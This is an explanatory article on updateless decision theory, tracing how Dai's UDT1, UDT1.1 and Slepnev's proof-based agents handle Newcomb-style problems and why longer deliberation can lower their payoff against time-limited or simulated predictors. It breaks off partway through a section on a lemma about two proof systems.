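# How updateless decision theory fails when the agent deliberates for a long time

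## Newcomb's problem and how updateless decision theory computes a choice

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice in which an agent judges its options by the consequences it would have expected before observing anything. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the internet forum LessWrong. He had in mind agents that are computer programs, which others can copy, run and predict. Older decision theories lead such agents into several well-known paradoxes.

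UDT resolves many of those paradoxes. Between 2009 and 2012, however, the AI researcher Gary Drescher, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev and Dai described problems in which an agent that follows UDT earns less because it has more time to compute, even though there is no penalty for using that time. Dai asked whether these failures have one cause or only look alike. Several of the problems are variants of Newcomb's problem, which UDT solves in its ordinary form.

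### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor then went away. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has a record of 99% correct predictions.

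Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already settled and together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Defenders of causal decision theory answer that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor ignores how an agent reasons, and that anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

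UDT also one-boxes, but for a different reason. A reliable predictor must compute what the agent's program will return, either by running a copy or by equivalent reasoning. The prediction and the act therefore both depend on the same mathematical fact, the output of this program on this input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them. An agent that supposes its program returns "one box" must also suppose that the predictor computed the same output, and hence that the box is full.

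### UDT1 and the choice of an output

Dai's first version, now called UDT1, turns this reasoning into a procedure.

1. The designer gives the agent a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, each a description of a way the world might be, together with a utility function U over the ways in which those programs might run. Some of the programs call the agent's own source code as a subroutine.
2. The agent receives an input X, a string that encodes all its memories and sensory data.
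3. For each output Y that it could return, a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition", M, estimates how the world programs would run if the agent's source code returned Y on input X. The estimate is a probability for each combination E of execution histories.
4. The agent works out the expected utility of each Y and returns the Y with the highest.

In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the quantity in the last step is

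EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all combinations E. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor there is one world program, which calls the agent once to fill the box and once to hand over the money. If M traces both calls, one-boxing scores 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000.

None of these steps removes the world programs that conflict with X, which is what makes the theory updateless. Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it sees paying only as a loss. A UDT1 agent still counts both branches. If it pays on heads, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing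 would leave it with $100 in both branches, so it pays.

Where no one is predicting the agent, the same procedure gives the answers of ordinary Bayesian updating. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red and receives a logarithmic score. The answers with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing are the Bayesian ones, such as 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. The answer the agent gives after seeing certain draws affects its score only in orders that begin with those draws, so the other orders don't affect the comparison.

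### UDT1.1 and the choice of a policy

UDT1 chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing outputs this way, one input at a time, would produce the best policy, meaning the best rule for what to do on every input. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample. A world program runs the agent twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2, and each copy returns A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the two outputs differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about the total, which is $20 or $0.

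For the copy that receives input 1, whether A is a good output depends on what the same source code returns on input 2, and supposing that it returns A on input 1 does not settle that. If M assigns even odds to the other copy's output, A and B are each worth 10. If M assigns probability 1 to the outputs matching because the code is identical, each is worth 0. A and B tie either way, and since the copies share their code, they break the tie the same way. If the rule is alphabetical, both return A and earn nothing.

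UDT1 can solve this problem if someone writes a suitable M by hand. Suppose that when copy 1 runs M, it predicts that copy 2 will return B, and when copy 2 runs M, it predicts that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they collect $20. This M meets every requirement in the definition, so some UDT1 agents do solve the problem. But whoever wrote M had already solved the coordination problem and put the solution into the agent's beliefs, and UDT1 doesn't explain how an agent would find that solution.

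Dai's repair, UDT1.1, makes the policy itself the object of choice. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

finds the best mapping f\*, and only then looks at its input X and returns f\*(X). In the example there are four mappings. "A on both" and "B on both" are worth 0, and the two that give different outputs are worth 20. There is still a tie, but now it does no harm. Both copies perform the same calculation, which does not involve their inputs, so they settle on the same mapping and apply it to different numbers. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), a review of the theory's history, describes the flaw in UDT1 in the language of game theory. An agent's copies in different situations are like players who all want the same thing, and such players can still get stuck where none of them gains by changing its own move although all would gain by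 changing together.

In Newcomb's problem the agent has only one input, so choosing an output is equivalent to choosing a policy, and UDT1 and UDT1.1 produce the same choice.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Neither version explains how the mathematical intuition works. For simple worlds formal proof can take its place, and Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, described an agent built on that idea. The world is a program without any randomness, which calls the agent and returns a payoff. Newcomb's problem looks like this, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

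```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The agent has the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", then takes the action with the largest u it found.

Such statements can mislead the agent because, in logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. The agent is a deterministic program and will take only one action, so any implication that begins with the other action is true regardless of what it concludes. Suppose the search found a proof that the agent two-boxes. The agent could then prove that one-boxing yields $0, since anything follows from a false premise. If it stopped there and two-boxed, the proof would be correct, and nothing would expose the mistake. Slepnev's answer was that the agent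 could also prove from the same false premise that one-boxing yields $10 million, and would then one-box and refute the proof that it two-boxes. But this works only if the search continues long enough to find the $10 million proof. A search without a length limit may stop too soon, and a limit has to be chosen by hand.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, removed the limit using an idea he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. It can also determine whether a statement has a proof, because a program that searches all possible proofs for a proof of the statement stops exactly when one exists. Both the world and the agent can use the oracle. The agent reasons in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms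 for the whole numbers, and proceeds as follows.

1. If PA proves that agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise find, for every action a, a number u such that PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the largest u.

In step 1, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe, the agent takes any action that it has just proved it will not take. If PA proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action, because the agent would then take that action and make the statement false. The agent therefore never acts in step 1, but including the step in the code keeps PA from ruling out any action in advance, which eliminates the empty implications.

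The proof that this agent one-boxes is short. By substituting 1 or 2 for agent() in both places where it occurs in the world program, PA can prove that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000. This doesn't require the agent's code, so step 2 finds at least these two implications. If PA also proved a rival implication, say that one-boxing yields 42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box, because the payoff cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000. But step 1 would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning excludes rival values for two-boxing. Step 2 therefore finds only the two correct values, and step 3 returns 1.

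This argument requires PA to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which only rules out proving both a statement and its negation. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" at the crucial point and changed it to "unsound" after a reader's correction. PA cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent cannot use this argument to prove what it will do. Someone working in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can use it because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The agent chooses well by one-boxing because it cannot prove in its own system that it will one-box.

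In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen found that for one class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour. Proof search is one approach to the underlying difficulty of reasoning about acts that a deterministic agent will not perform. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein also consider a second approach, which uses graphical models.

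### What the one-boxing proof assumes

The proof depends on the agent only through the value of agent(). This is legitimate because Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, meaning that the payoff depends only on what the agent outputs, not on how it computes the output. For example, any two programs that return 1 receive the same million dollars. A world that paid a dollar to every agent whose source code, read as a number, is prime would not be decision-determined, and an agent's choice of action there could not affect its payoff.

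Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar idea to judge whether a problem is a fair test of a decision theory. Informally, they call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which an agent with accurate beliefs does worse by following their own theory, a close relative of UDT, than by following a rival. They also admit that fairness is hard to define exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of one particular agent and punishes everybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, yet the copied agent always loses. The discussion below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses a narrower definition, in which a problem is fair if the agent can easily prove what each action leads to. One participant there concedes that the approach has no good account of problems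 that are even slightly unfair.

The agent must also be able to recognise that the predictor is computing the agent's own choice. This is trivial in the program above, since both calls go to the same subroutine. If the predictor ran different code with the same behaviour, the agent could still one-box, provided that PA proved the two programs equivalent. Without such a proof, the agent cannot use any link between its choice and the million.

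The model also leaves out computation time. The world program calls agent(), waits however long the answer takes, and fills the box. With an oracle that answers every question instantly, it is not clear what "long" deliberation would mean. Real predictors and agents have finite computing power. If the predictor's behavior depends on how many steps the agent takes, two agents that return the same output may find different sums in the box, so the problem is no longer decision-determined.

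### Logical uncertainty and the tick

An agent with finite computing power does not know everything that follows from what it knows. It may have a program's complete source code and still not know what the program returns, because it has not finished running it. This is logical uncertainty. Unlike with ordinary uncertainty, more calculation can remove it without any new observation of the world. Dai recognised that his agents would face logical uncertainty, and wrote that how to handle it was an open problem. The mathematical intuition was a placeholder for a solution, and he described the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as temporary too.

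M can assign high probability to true statements and low probability to false ones and still lead the agent to a bad choice, as a commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 if it returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. M assigns 99% probability to "returning 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "returning 2 implies a payoff of 5", so the agent returns 2 and receives 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false. M therefore scores well on accuracy, although the agent received 995 less than it could have. A UDT agent needs good estimates for the outputs it does not return, and a score based on truth alone cannot check those.

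The estimates also depend on how long M has been running. Let M(t) be the mathematical intuition after t ticks, where a tick is one step of computation, such as one step of a Turing machine. With a budget of t ticks, UDT1 returns the output that M(t) ranks highest, and with a larger budget it may return a different one. In updateless decision theory, an observation X never removes a possible world from consideration, but the result of a calculation can. Once M has computed that some program returns 0, the agent stops giving weight to the possibility that the program returns 1.

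### Deliberation that costs something and deliberation that does harm

Long deliberation can be a bad idea simply because it uses up valuable resources, and UDT1.1 is an extreme case. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* estimates the work involved in comparing all policies one by one. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent might have to act, and so 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with more than 300 digits. No physical computer could finish the comparison. An agent with limited time or energy has to stop early or accept an approximation, and it must weigh the benefit of further thought against the resources it would use. This is a serious obstacle to building such an agent, but it is not a paradox, because the agent would still prefer to deliberate longer if doing so used no resources.

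The failures that Dai, Drescher and Slepnev described remain even when the agent isn't charged for ticks. Let V(t) be an agent's expected payoff with a budget of t ticks, before subtracting any charge for them. Deliberation is harmful if V(t) falls as t grows, and merely costly if V(t) rises or stays level and the agent loses only through the charge. In the agent simulates predictor problem, for instance, the agent has enough computing power to work out what Newcomb's predictor predicted. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents this problem as a case in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent.

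This kind of harm is surprising because an agent with spare ticks could apparently ignore them and return the output it would have returned with fewer. In a decision-determined problem, doing so would give the same payoff. So if V(t) falls, either the payoff depends on something other than the output, such as the time the agent took, or the extra calculation changed M's estimates and led the agent to a worse output.

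## Two versions of Newcomb's problem with a time-limited predictor

On 12 April 2010, Dai sent two problems to a decision theory mailing list. In both, the payoff depends on how an agent computes its output as well as on the output itself. He was replying to Nesov, who wanted to describe an agent's environment, including any predictor, as a function of the agent's policy. Dai thought this was impossible in general, and both problems are counterexamples to Nesov's approach. He later reposted the message in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

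### A predictor that stops simulating

In the first problem, Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 ticks before filling the boxes. If the simulation returns "one box" within that time, Omega puts the million in the opaque box. If it returns "two boxes", or is still running at the end, Omega leaves the box empty. The agent then has 10^200 ticks to make its actual choice, with no penalty for using them. No real computer could run that long. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, a set of slides on contests between predictors and the agents they try to predict, cites an estimate that the universe has performed fewer than 10^120 operations. But the problem needs only a wide gap between the two limits, so 100 and 10,000 ticks might be enough for a simple agent.

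The agent's payoff depends on what it returns and when:

| Output | Returned within 10^100 ticks | Returned later |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that a UDT1 agent runs its mathematical intuition, M, for as long as its free ticks last.

1. The simulated copy starts running M and is still running it at tick 10^100. Omega stops the simulation and leaves the opaque box empty.
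2. The actual agent runs the same code, so it also passes tick 10^100 without an answer. It still has almost all of its 10^200 ticks, which is enough to repeat Omega's simulation and find that it never finished.
3. M now estimates that one-boxing yields nothing and that two-boxing yields $1,000.
4. The agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

An agent that runs M for only 10^90 ticks can earn $1,000,000. It can tell from its own code that it will finish in time, and therefore that Omega's simulation of it will finish too. If M has derived this by the time it stops, the agent one-boxes and finds the box full. The UDT1 agent earns $999,000 less because it uses the extra ticks.

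The extra calculation leads the UDT1 agent to the better output, two-boxing, because the box is already empty by the time it answers. Ignoring what M computes after the deadline would not help. An agent that settled on one-boxing in its first thousand ticks and then idled until tick 10^200 would find the box empty and get nothing, $1,000 less than UDT1.

UDT1.1 does no better, because with a single input its only policies are one-boxing and two-boxing. Returning "one box" at tick 1,000 and returning it at tick 10^150 are the same policy, yet the first earns $1,000,000 and the second earns nothing. The environment is therefore not a function of the policy, as Dai objected to Nesov. Dai concluded that many properties of the computation behind a decision, besides its final output, can affect the environment. He was unsure whether UDT1 fails here for the same reason as in Drescher's "agent simulates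 predictor" problem.

A designer who knew about the problem could cap M at 10^90 ticks, but then the designer would have solved the problem for the agent, as does whoever writes M by hand in the coordination problem. The same cap would be too high for a predictor that stopped at 10^80 ticks and too low for a problem that rewards a longer calculation.

One might also object that the problem is unfair because it penalises an agent for its inner workings. On the informal definition that Yudkowsky and Soares use, whether it is unfair depends on whether an agent's response time is part of its behaviour. It seems reasonable to say that it is, because Omega announces the rule in advance and any program that one-boxes before the deadline gets the million, however it is written.

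### The limited predictor problem

In 2012 Slepnev gave this problem a general form, the limited predictor problem. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent has not finished. As a world program, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, it looks like this:

```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if run(agent, N) == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
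    return opaque + 1000
```

Here run(agent, N) returns the agent's output if the agent finishes within N steps, and 2 otherwise.

The program "return 1" wins the million, but Slepnev did not count it as a solution. He wanted one agent that works out the right answer to each problem in a class of similar ones, including one with actions 1 and 2 swapped. N also has to be large enough for the agent to read the problem.

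The only difference from the ordinary Newcomb program is that run(agent, N) replaces the first call to agent(). In the ordinary program, substituting 1 for agent() was enough to show that the box is filled. Here that works only if run(agent, N) equals agent(), so the agent must also prove that it will finish within N steps.

### Why a halting oracle is enough

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* can prove this if N is large enough. Suppose the predictor can simulate the agent step by step, including its oracle calls, and that each call takes one step.

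The agent leaves all the difficult work to the oracle. Playing chicken takes two questions, one for each action. The problem allows four payoffs ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000), so finding the payoff of each action takes at most eight more questions. Writing out the questions, including the world's source code, also takes few steps compared with a large N. PA can therefore prove an upper bound B on the agent's running time from the agent's code, whatever the oracle answers.

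If B is less than N, PA proves that the simulation finishes and that run(agent, N) equals agent(), so the world program reduces to the ordinary Newcomb program. The earlier proof then applies, so the agent one-boxes within B steps and the predictor correctly predicts this.

The oracle works because it makes deliberation almost instantaneous. An agent without one has to spend time searching for its proofs while the predictor's clock is running.

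### Why exhaustive search fails when N is random

The simplest search checks every string of symbols, in order of length, to see whether it is a proof. Slepnev found that for most values of N, this search cannot finish in time.

The argument concerns algorithmically random numbers. A number is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the number's binary form can output it. Most large numbers are algorithmically random, because there are too few short programs to output them all. For example, fewer than one in 200,000 of the numbers with 1,000 binary digits can be output by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the number.

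1. Let N be large and algorithmically random. The predictor has to know when to stop, so its source code must define N. The definition takes about log N bits, with the logarithm in base 2, since nothing much shorter would specify N.
2. A proof about the world program has to quote that program, which includes the predictor. With the rest of the code, any relevant proof is longer than log N bits.
3. The number of strings doubles with each additional bit. To reach strings longer than log N bits, the search must first go through about N shorter ones.
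4. The search therefore takes more than N steps. The predictor stops its simulation after N and leaves the opaque box empty.

Suppose N is a random 1,000-bit number written out in full in the predictor's code. N is then between 2^999 and 2^1000, or at most about 10^301. There are 2^1000 − 1 strings shorter than 1,000 bits, which is at least N, so even an agent that needed only one tick to check each string would use up N ticks before reaching the first string long enough to contain N. The proof must also contain the rest of the program and the reasoning. If these added only 100 bits, the search would take about 10^30 times as long.

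Proof length here means the number of symbols, not lines, because the number of symbols determines how long exhaustive search takes, as a commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* explains. Exhaustive search can't feasibly find even a three-line proof if one line contains a random 1,000-bit number. The commenter also points out that the obvious proof of what a program returns, which writes down every stage of its run, is longer than the run itself. After n ticks the program may have filled n cells of memory, so describing all n stages can take about n^2 symbols. The agent therefore needs a shorter argument that it will finish in time, such as a general bound on the length of its search.

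Slepnev's result applies to exhaustive search but not to some other methods. The difficulty comes from generating every proof from scratch, including the part that restates the problem. A person who read the world program would see at once that N is enormous and that a quick answer will arrive in time. A program could do something similar if it treated the world's code as given and used a short name for N in its proofs. It would then need to read N only once, which takes about 1,000 steps.

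### Whether the obstacle applies to 10^100

Dai's limit, 10^100, is not algorithmically random. It has 333 binary digits, but a programmer can write it as 10**100, which is seven characters, or 56 bits at eight bits per character. The predictor's code can therefore be shorter than log N, and the argument from random numbers does not apply.

Exhaustive search would probably fail anyway. At one tick per string, 10^100 ticks are enough to check all strings of up to 331 bits, or about 41 characters. A proof would have to quote all the code, and the five-line world program above is already more than 1,000 bits long in the same encoding, without the code of the agent or the simulation. Even the agent that Slepnev designed to reason about its own running time is guaranteed to succeed only with far larger limits, such as those that need triple exponentials to write down.

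Dai's original problem does not depend on this inefficiency. His M can be any procedure for estimating consequences, and a sensible one would determine long before tick 10^100 that an agent who one-boxes early finds the box full. UDT1 would still keep running M, because no step in UDT1 compares the consequences of answering now with those of answering later.

### A million boxes

Dai called his other problem roughly the opposite of this one. Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has already spent 10^100 ticks predicting which box the agent will take, using every computational shortcut it could find. It left the predicted box empty and put $1,000,000 in each of the others. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 ticks to decide, but no copy of the predictor's source code.

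Someone whose choice had no connection with the prediction could hardly lose. Any box they picked would be full with a probability of 999,999 in a million, for an average of $999,999. A UDT1 agent is likely to get nothing. For each box i, M estimates the probability p(i) that Omega predicted i, supposing that the agent returns i. The value of taking that box is

EU(i) = (1 − p(i)) · 1,000,000.

Nothing in the problem distinguishes one box from another, so their values tie and the agent uses its tie-breaking rule. If the rule is to take the lowest-numbered box, the agent takes box 1. Omega can work this out without repeating M's calculation, because it only has to notice the symmetry and read the rule.

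M might instead rate some inconspicuous box, say number 738,201, as harder to predict. But if the agent's code reliably leads it to that box, a predictor that can follow the code will leave the box empty. The agent could make its choice hard to predict by running a process of just over 10^100 steps and reading the box number from the result. If the process had no shortcuts, Omega would run out of time and have to guess. UDT1 gives the agent no reason to do this, because it compares box numbers and not the ways of arriving at them.

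This plan is also fragile. The agent's advantage of 10^50 ticks is tiny next to 10^100, so a shortcut that saved Omega one step in every 10^50 would cancel it.

Stopping early wins the million from the time-limited predictor but does not help here, because if the agent finishes within 10^100 ticks, Omega can run its program to the end and see which box it takes. Waiting is not enough either. If the agent chooses box 1 immediately and idles until its last tick, Omega can skip the idling and still predict the choice. To be unpredictable, the agent must make its choice depend on computation that Omega cannot complete.

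The agent might do better if it had the predictor's source code. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes how an agent can defeat a known predictor by simulating it, waiting for its prediction, and doing something else. The standard proof that no program can decide for every program whether it halts uses the same idea. The agent must know how the predictor works and have enough computing power to simulate it. With 10^100 + 10^50 ticks, it might have enough power if it can simulate each of the predictor's ticks in one tick or less, but Dai doesn't give it the code.

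In a comment on Nesov's post, Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world it should be unpredictable to. The question matters because the same agent may also face Newcomb's problem, where being predictable earns it the million. Nesov replied that his post was not a complete decision procedure.

Repeated play would change the contest because each side could learn from earlier rounds. According to *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, for any fixed limit on computing time there is a predictor that can learn to predict every agent within the limit, and an agent that can learn to evade every predictor within it. The side that can simulate all its possible opponents wins. Dai's agent chooses only once, so it can't learn this way.

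### Randomness from outside

A simpler way to escape prediction is to choose at random. The researcher Scott Garrabrant discussed a smaller version of the million-box problem in a comment on Slepnev's post *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). Omega simulates the agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent will not pick. Garrabrant observed that a deterministic machine cannot win this game without an outside source of randomness. With a fair coin, it wins half the time. If there are k boxes and Omega fills all but the predicted one, a random choice finds a full box with probability (k − 1)/k, which is nearly 1 for a million boxes.

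The randomness must come from outside the agent's code. An ordinary random number generator is a deterministic program that starts from some initial number, and a predictor that knows the program and that number can reproduce its results. Omega's simulation also must not share the agent's random draws, because if the simulated agent and the actual agent get the same coin flip, they pick the same box.

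UDT1 will use a suitable random device if someone offers it one. If "take the box chosen by this random device" is one of the available outputs, M can estimate its value at $999,999, compared with $0 for any particular box that Omega foresees, so the agent returns that output. Similarly, if the agent's input contains noise that Omega could not observe, UDT1.1 can choose a policy that reads the box number from the noise.

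Whether an agent has such randomness depends on the situation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that others can sometimes predict an AI agent by running a copy of it, but that the agent may have a source of randomness the simulator cannot predict. Garrabrant thought that theorists should study both deterministic and randomising UDT agents, and said he did not know which kind he was. He also thought the case of an agent that wants randomness but has none was no stranger than Newcomb's problem.

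Flipping a coin therefore deals with the million boxes, at least where the rules allow it, but it doesn't help with the time-limited predictor, which leaves the box empty for any agent that answers too late.

### The adversarial offer

The effect of randomness is clearer in a related problem, the adversarial offer, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2021. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. The seller has predicted the buyer's decision and put $3 in each box that it expected the buyer not to take. If the seller predicts accurately, buying either box loses $1, while declining costs nothing but leaves $3 in each box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that the buyer regrets every decision as soon as it is made, and that the problem has to prohibit randomising because randomising would solve it. A buyer who chooses a box by tossing a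 coin finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines a version in which the predictor simulates the buyer. The best policy is to choose a box at random if the simulated and actual buyers can randomise independently, and to take neither box otherwise.

People disagree about whether prohibiting randomisation makes sense. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues, about another unstable problem, that a real person who reasoned by causal decision theory would in effect randomise, even without intending to. If so, banning randomisation would amount to banning the theory, and the problem would no longer be interesting. The paper leaves open whether the argument extends to the adversarial offer. The argument is weak for a deterministic program, because a simulation can reproduce the program's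 hesitations exactly.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reduce the problem to two options and call it the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a0 pays 1/2 for certain. Option a1 pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a0, and 0 otherwise. Consider a deterministic agent that knows every logical fact, including its own choice, and always takes the option it believes is worth more. If it knows it will choose a0, a1 is worth 1, so it chooses a1. If it knows it will choose a1, a1 is worth 0, so it chooses a0. Both cases contradict what the agent knew, so no such agent can exist.

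The proof-based UDT agent with a halting oracle avoids the contradiction because PA cannot prove in advance what the agent will choose. PA proves that choosing a0 yields 1/2 and that choosing a1 yields 0, since an agent that returns a1 has a program that returns a1, so the agent takes a0. The version with a million boxes is harder because it has no safe option, since every particular box yields nothing against a predictor that can follow the agent's reasoning.

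### Learning to take the safe option

Oesterheld and his colleagues propose a different standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power that face a long sequence of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. To count as rational, the agent must meet two requirements.

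- On average, and in the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards it actually receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly. One hypothesis always recommends a0 and promises 1/2. The agent receives 1/2 whenever it tests this hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often and must eventually always estimate at least 1/2. Its estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, so it must also earn at least 1/2 on average. Option a1 pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so an agent that took a1 in a tenth of the rounds would average only 0.45. The agent must therefore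 choose a0 in a proportion of rounds that approaches 1. It may reject a rival hypothesis that recommends a1 and promises 1, because it receives 0 every time it tests that hypothesis.

The theory does not use the reward a1 would have given in the rounds when the agent took a0. This distinguishes it from approaches that minimise regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned with the best alternative. A deterministic agent in the Simplified Adversarial Offer has a regret of 1/2 whichever option it takes. With independent randomness, average regret can go to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues reject the idea that rationality requires this, because reducing regret can also reduce the reward.

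The example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent one-boxes. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more than that. An agent certain to one-box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one certain to two-box earns only 1/4 but has no regret.

They accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its machine, and the content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. But they don't want a theory of choice to depend on this, since they can imagine situations where an agent has no independent randomness.

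One of their theorems shows that an agent that learns over many rounds will on average earn at least as much as any option guarantees, provided it can identify that option and calculate the guarantee efficiently. With the million boxes, no box guarantees anything if Omega can always predict the agent's choice, so the theorem implies only an average of at least zero. If each round also offers a random device that Omega cannot predict, a second theorem applies, and the agent will learn to earn at least $999,999 on average.

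These results describe what an agent learns over an unlimited sequence of decisions, whereas Dai's agent decides once. Oesterheld and colleagues do not claim to know how an agent should spend a fixed amount of computation on a single problem. They write that no theory could give the best answer to that question for every problem.

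## When the agent can work out what the predictor did

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed the agent simulates predictor problem, a variant of Newcomb's problem with no deadline. Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

### Drescher's argument

Drescher assumes that the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

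1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted, so that prediction now has a probability of 1.
2. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own output. If the opaque box holds c dollars, one-boxing is therefore worth c and two-boxing is worth c + 1,000.
3. The agent takes both boxes, whatever c is.
4. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate it. It works through steps 1 to 3, predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

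The agent receives $1,000. The predictor correctly foresaw that the agent would two-box, and the agent's simulation correctly showed an empty box. An agent with a different decision theory that one-boxed here would receive $1,000,000, provided the predictor could recognise that it would one-box.

Let p1 be the probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, and p2 the probability that it is full if the agent two-boxes. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when

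p1 − p2 > 0.001.

After a little calculation, M might have established only that the predictor is reliable. It might then set p1 at 0.99 and p2 at 0.01, and the difference of 0.98 leads the agent to one-box. Once M has simulated the predictor, p1 and p2 are either both 0 or both 1, so the agent two-boxes. If the predictor can tell which of these two agents it is facing, the agent with less time to calculate earns about a thousand times as much as the other.

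Dai designed UDT to resist this kind of reversal when the information comes from observation. Suppose that the box is made of glass, and that Omega fills it if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. UDT1.1 compares policies before looking at its input, finds that one-boxing on "full" earns $1,000,000, and so forgoes the extra $1,000. This doesn't protect UDT from a prediction it computes itself, because that prediction is not part of the input. M computes it while comparing the policies, and from then on evaluates every policy with the same box contents.

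In a comment on Slepnev's post, Drescher said he had distilled his problem from earlier examples that Dai and others had given of a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Slepnev's proof-based version

Drescher's argument relies on what the predictor "understands" about the agent. Slepnev replaced this understanding with a search for proofs. His agent is proof-based, as in his earlier models, with a limit on the length of its proofs. The predictor generates all proofs up to a much lower limit and fills the box according to any proof it finds about the agent's action. It also has one axiom that the agent lacks, namely that the agent's proof system is consistent.

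The predictor can now reason about the agent without simulating it.

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the box holds X dollars, for some X.
2. It will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + 1,000.
3. If it one-boxes anyway, it must have found another proof, according to which one-boxing yields more than X + 1,000.
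4. Its system would then prove two different payoffs for an action that it actually takes, which would make the system inconsistent.
5. The extra axiom excludes this, so the agent two-boxes.

The predictor does not need to know X. A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* objected that Slepnev had not specified what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. In a later model, the predictor then leaves the box empty. That model also includes a case in which the agent one-boxes.

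### A lemma about the two systems

In the later model, one side uses ZFC but can only examine proofs of up to N symbols. The other side uses PA, which has weaker axioms, but it can search proofs of any length and can use an oracle to detect when a search will never succeed. Each side can therefore anticipate the other, though by different means.

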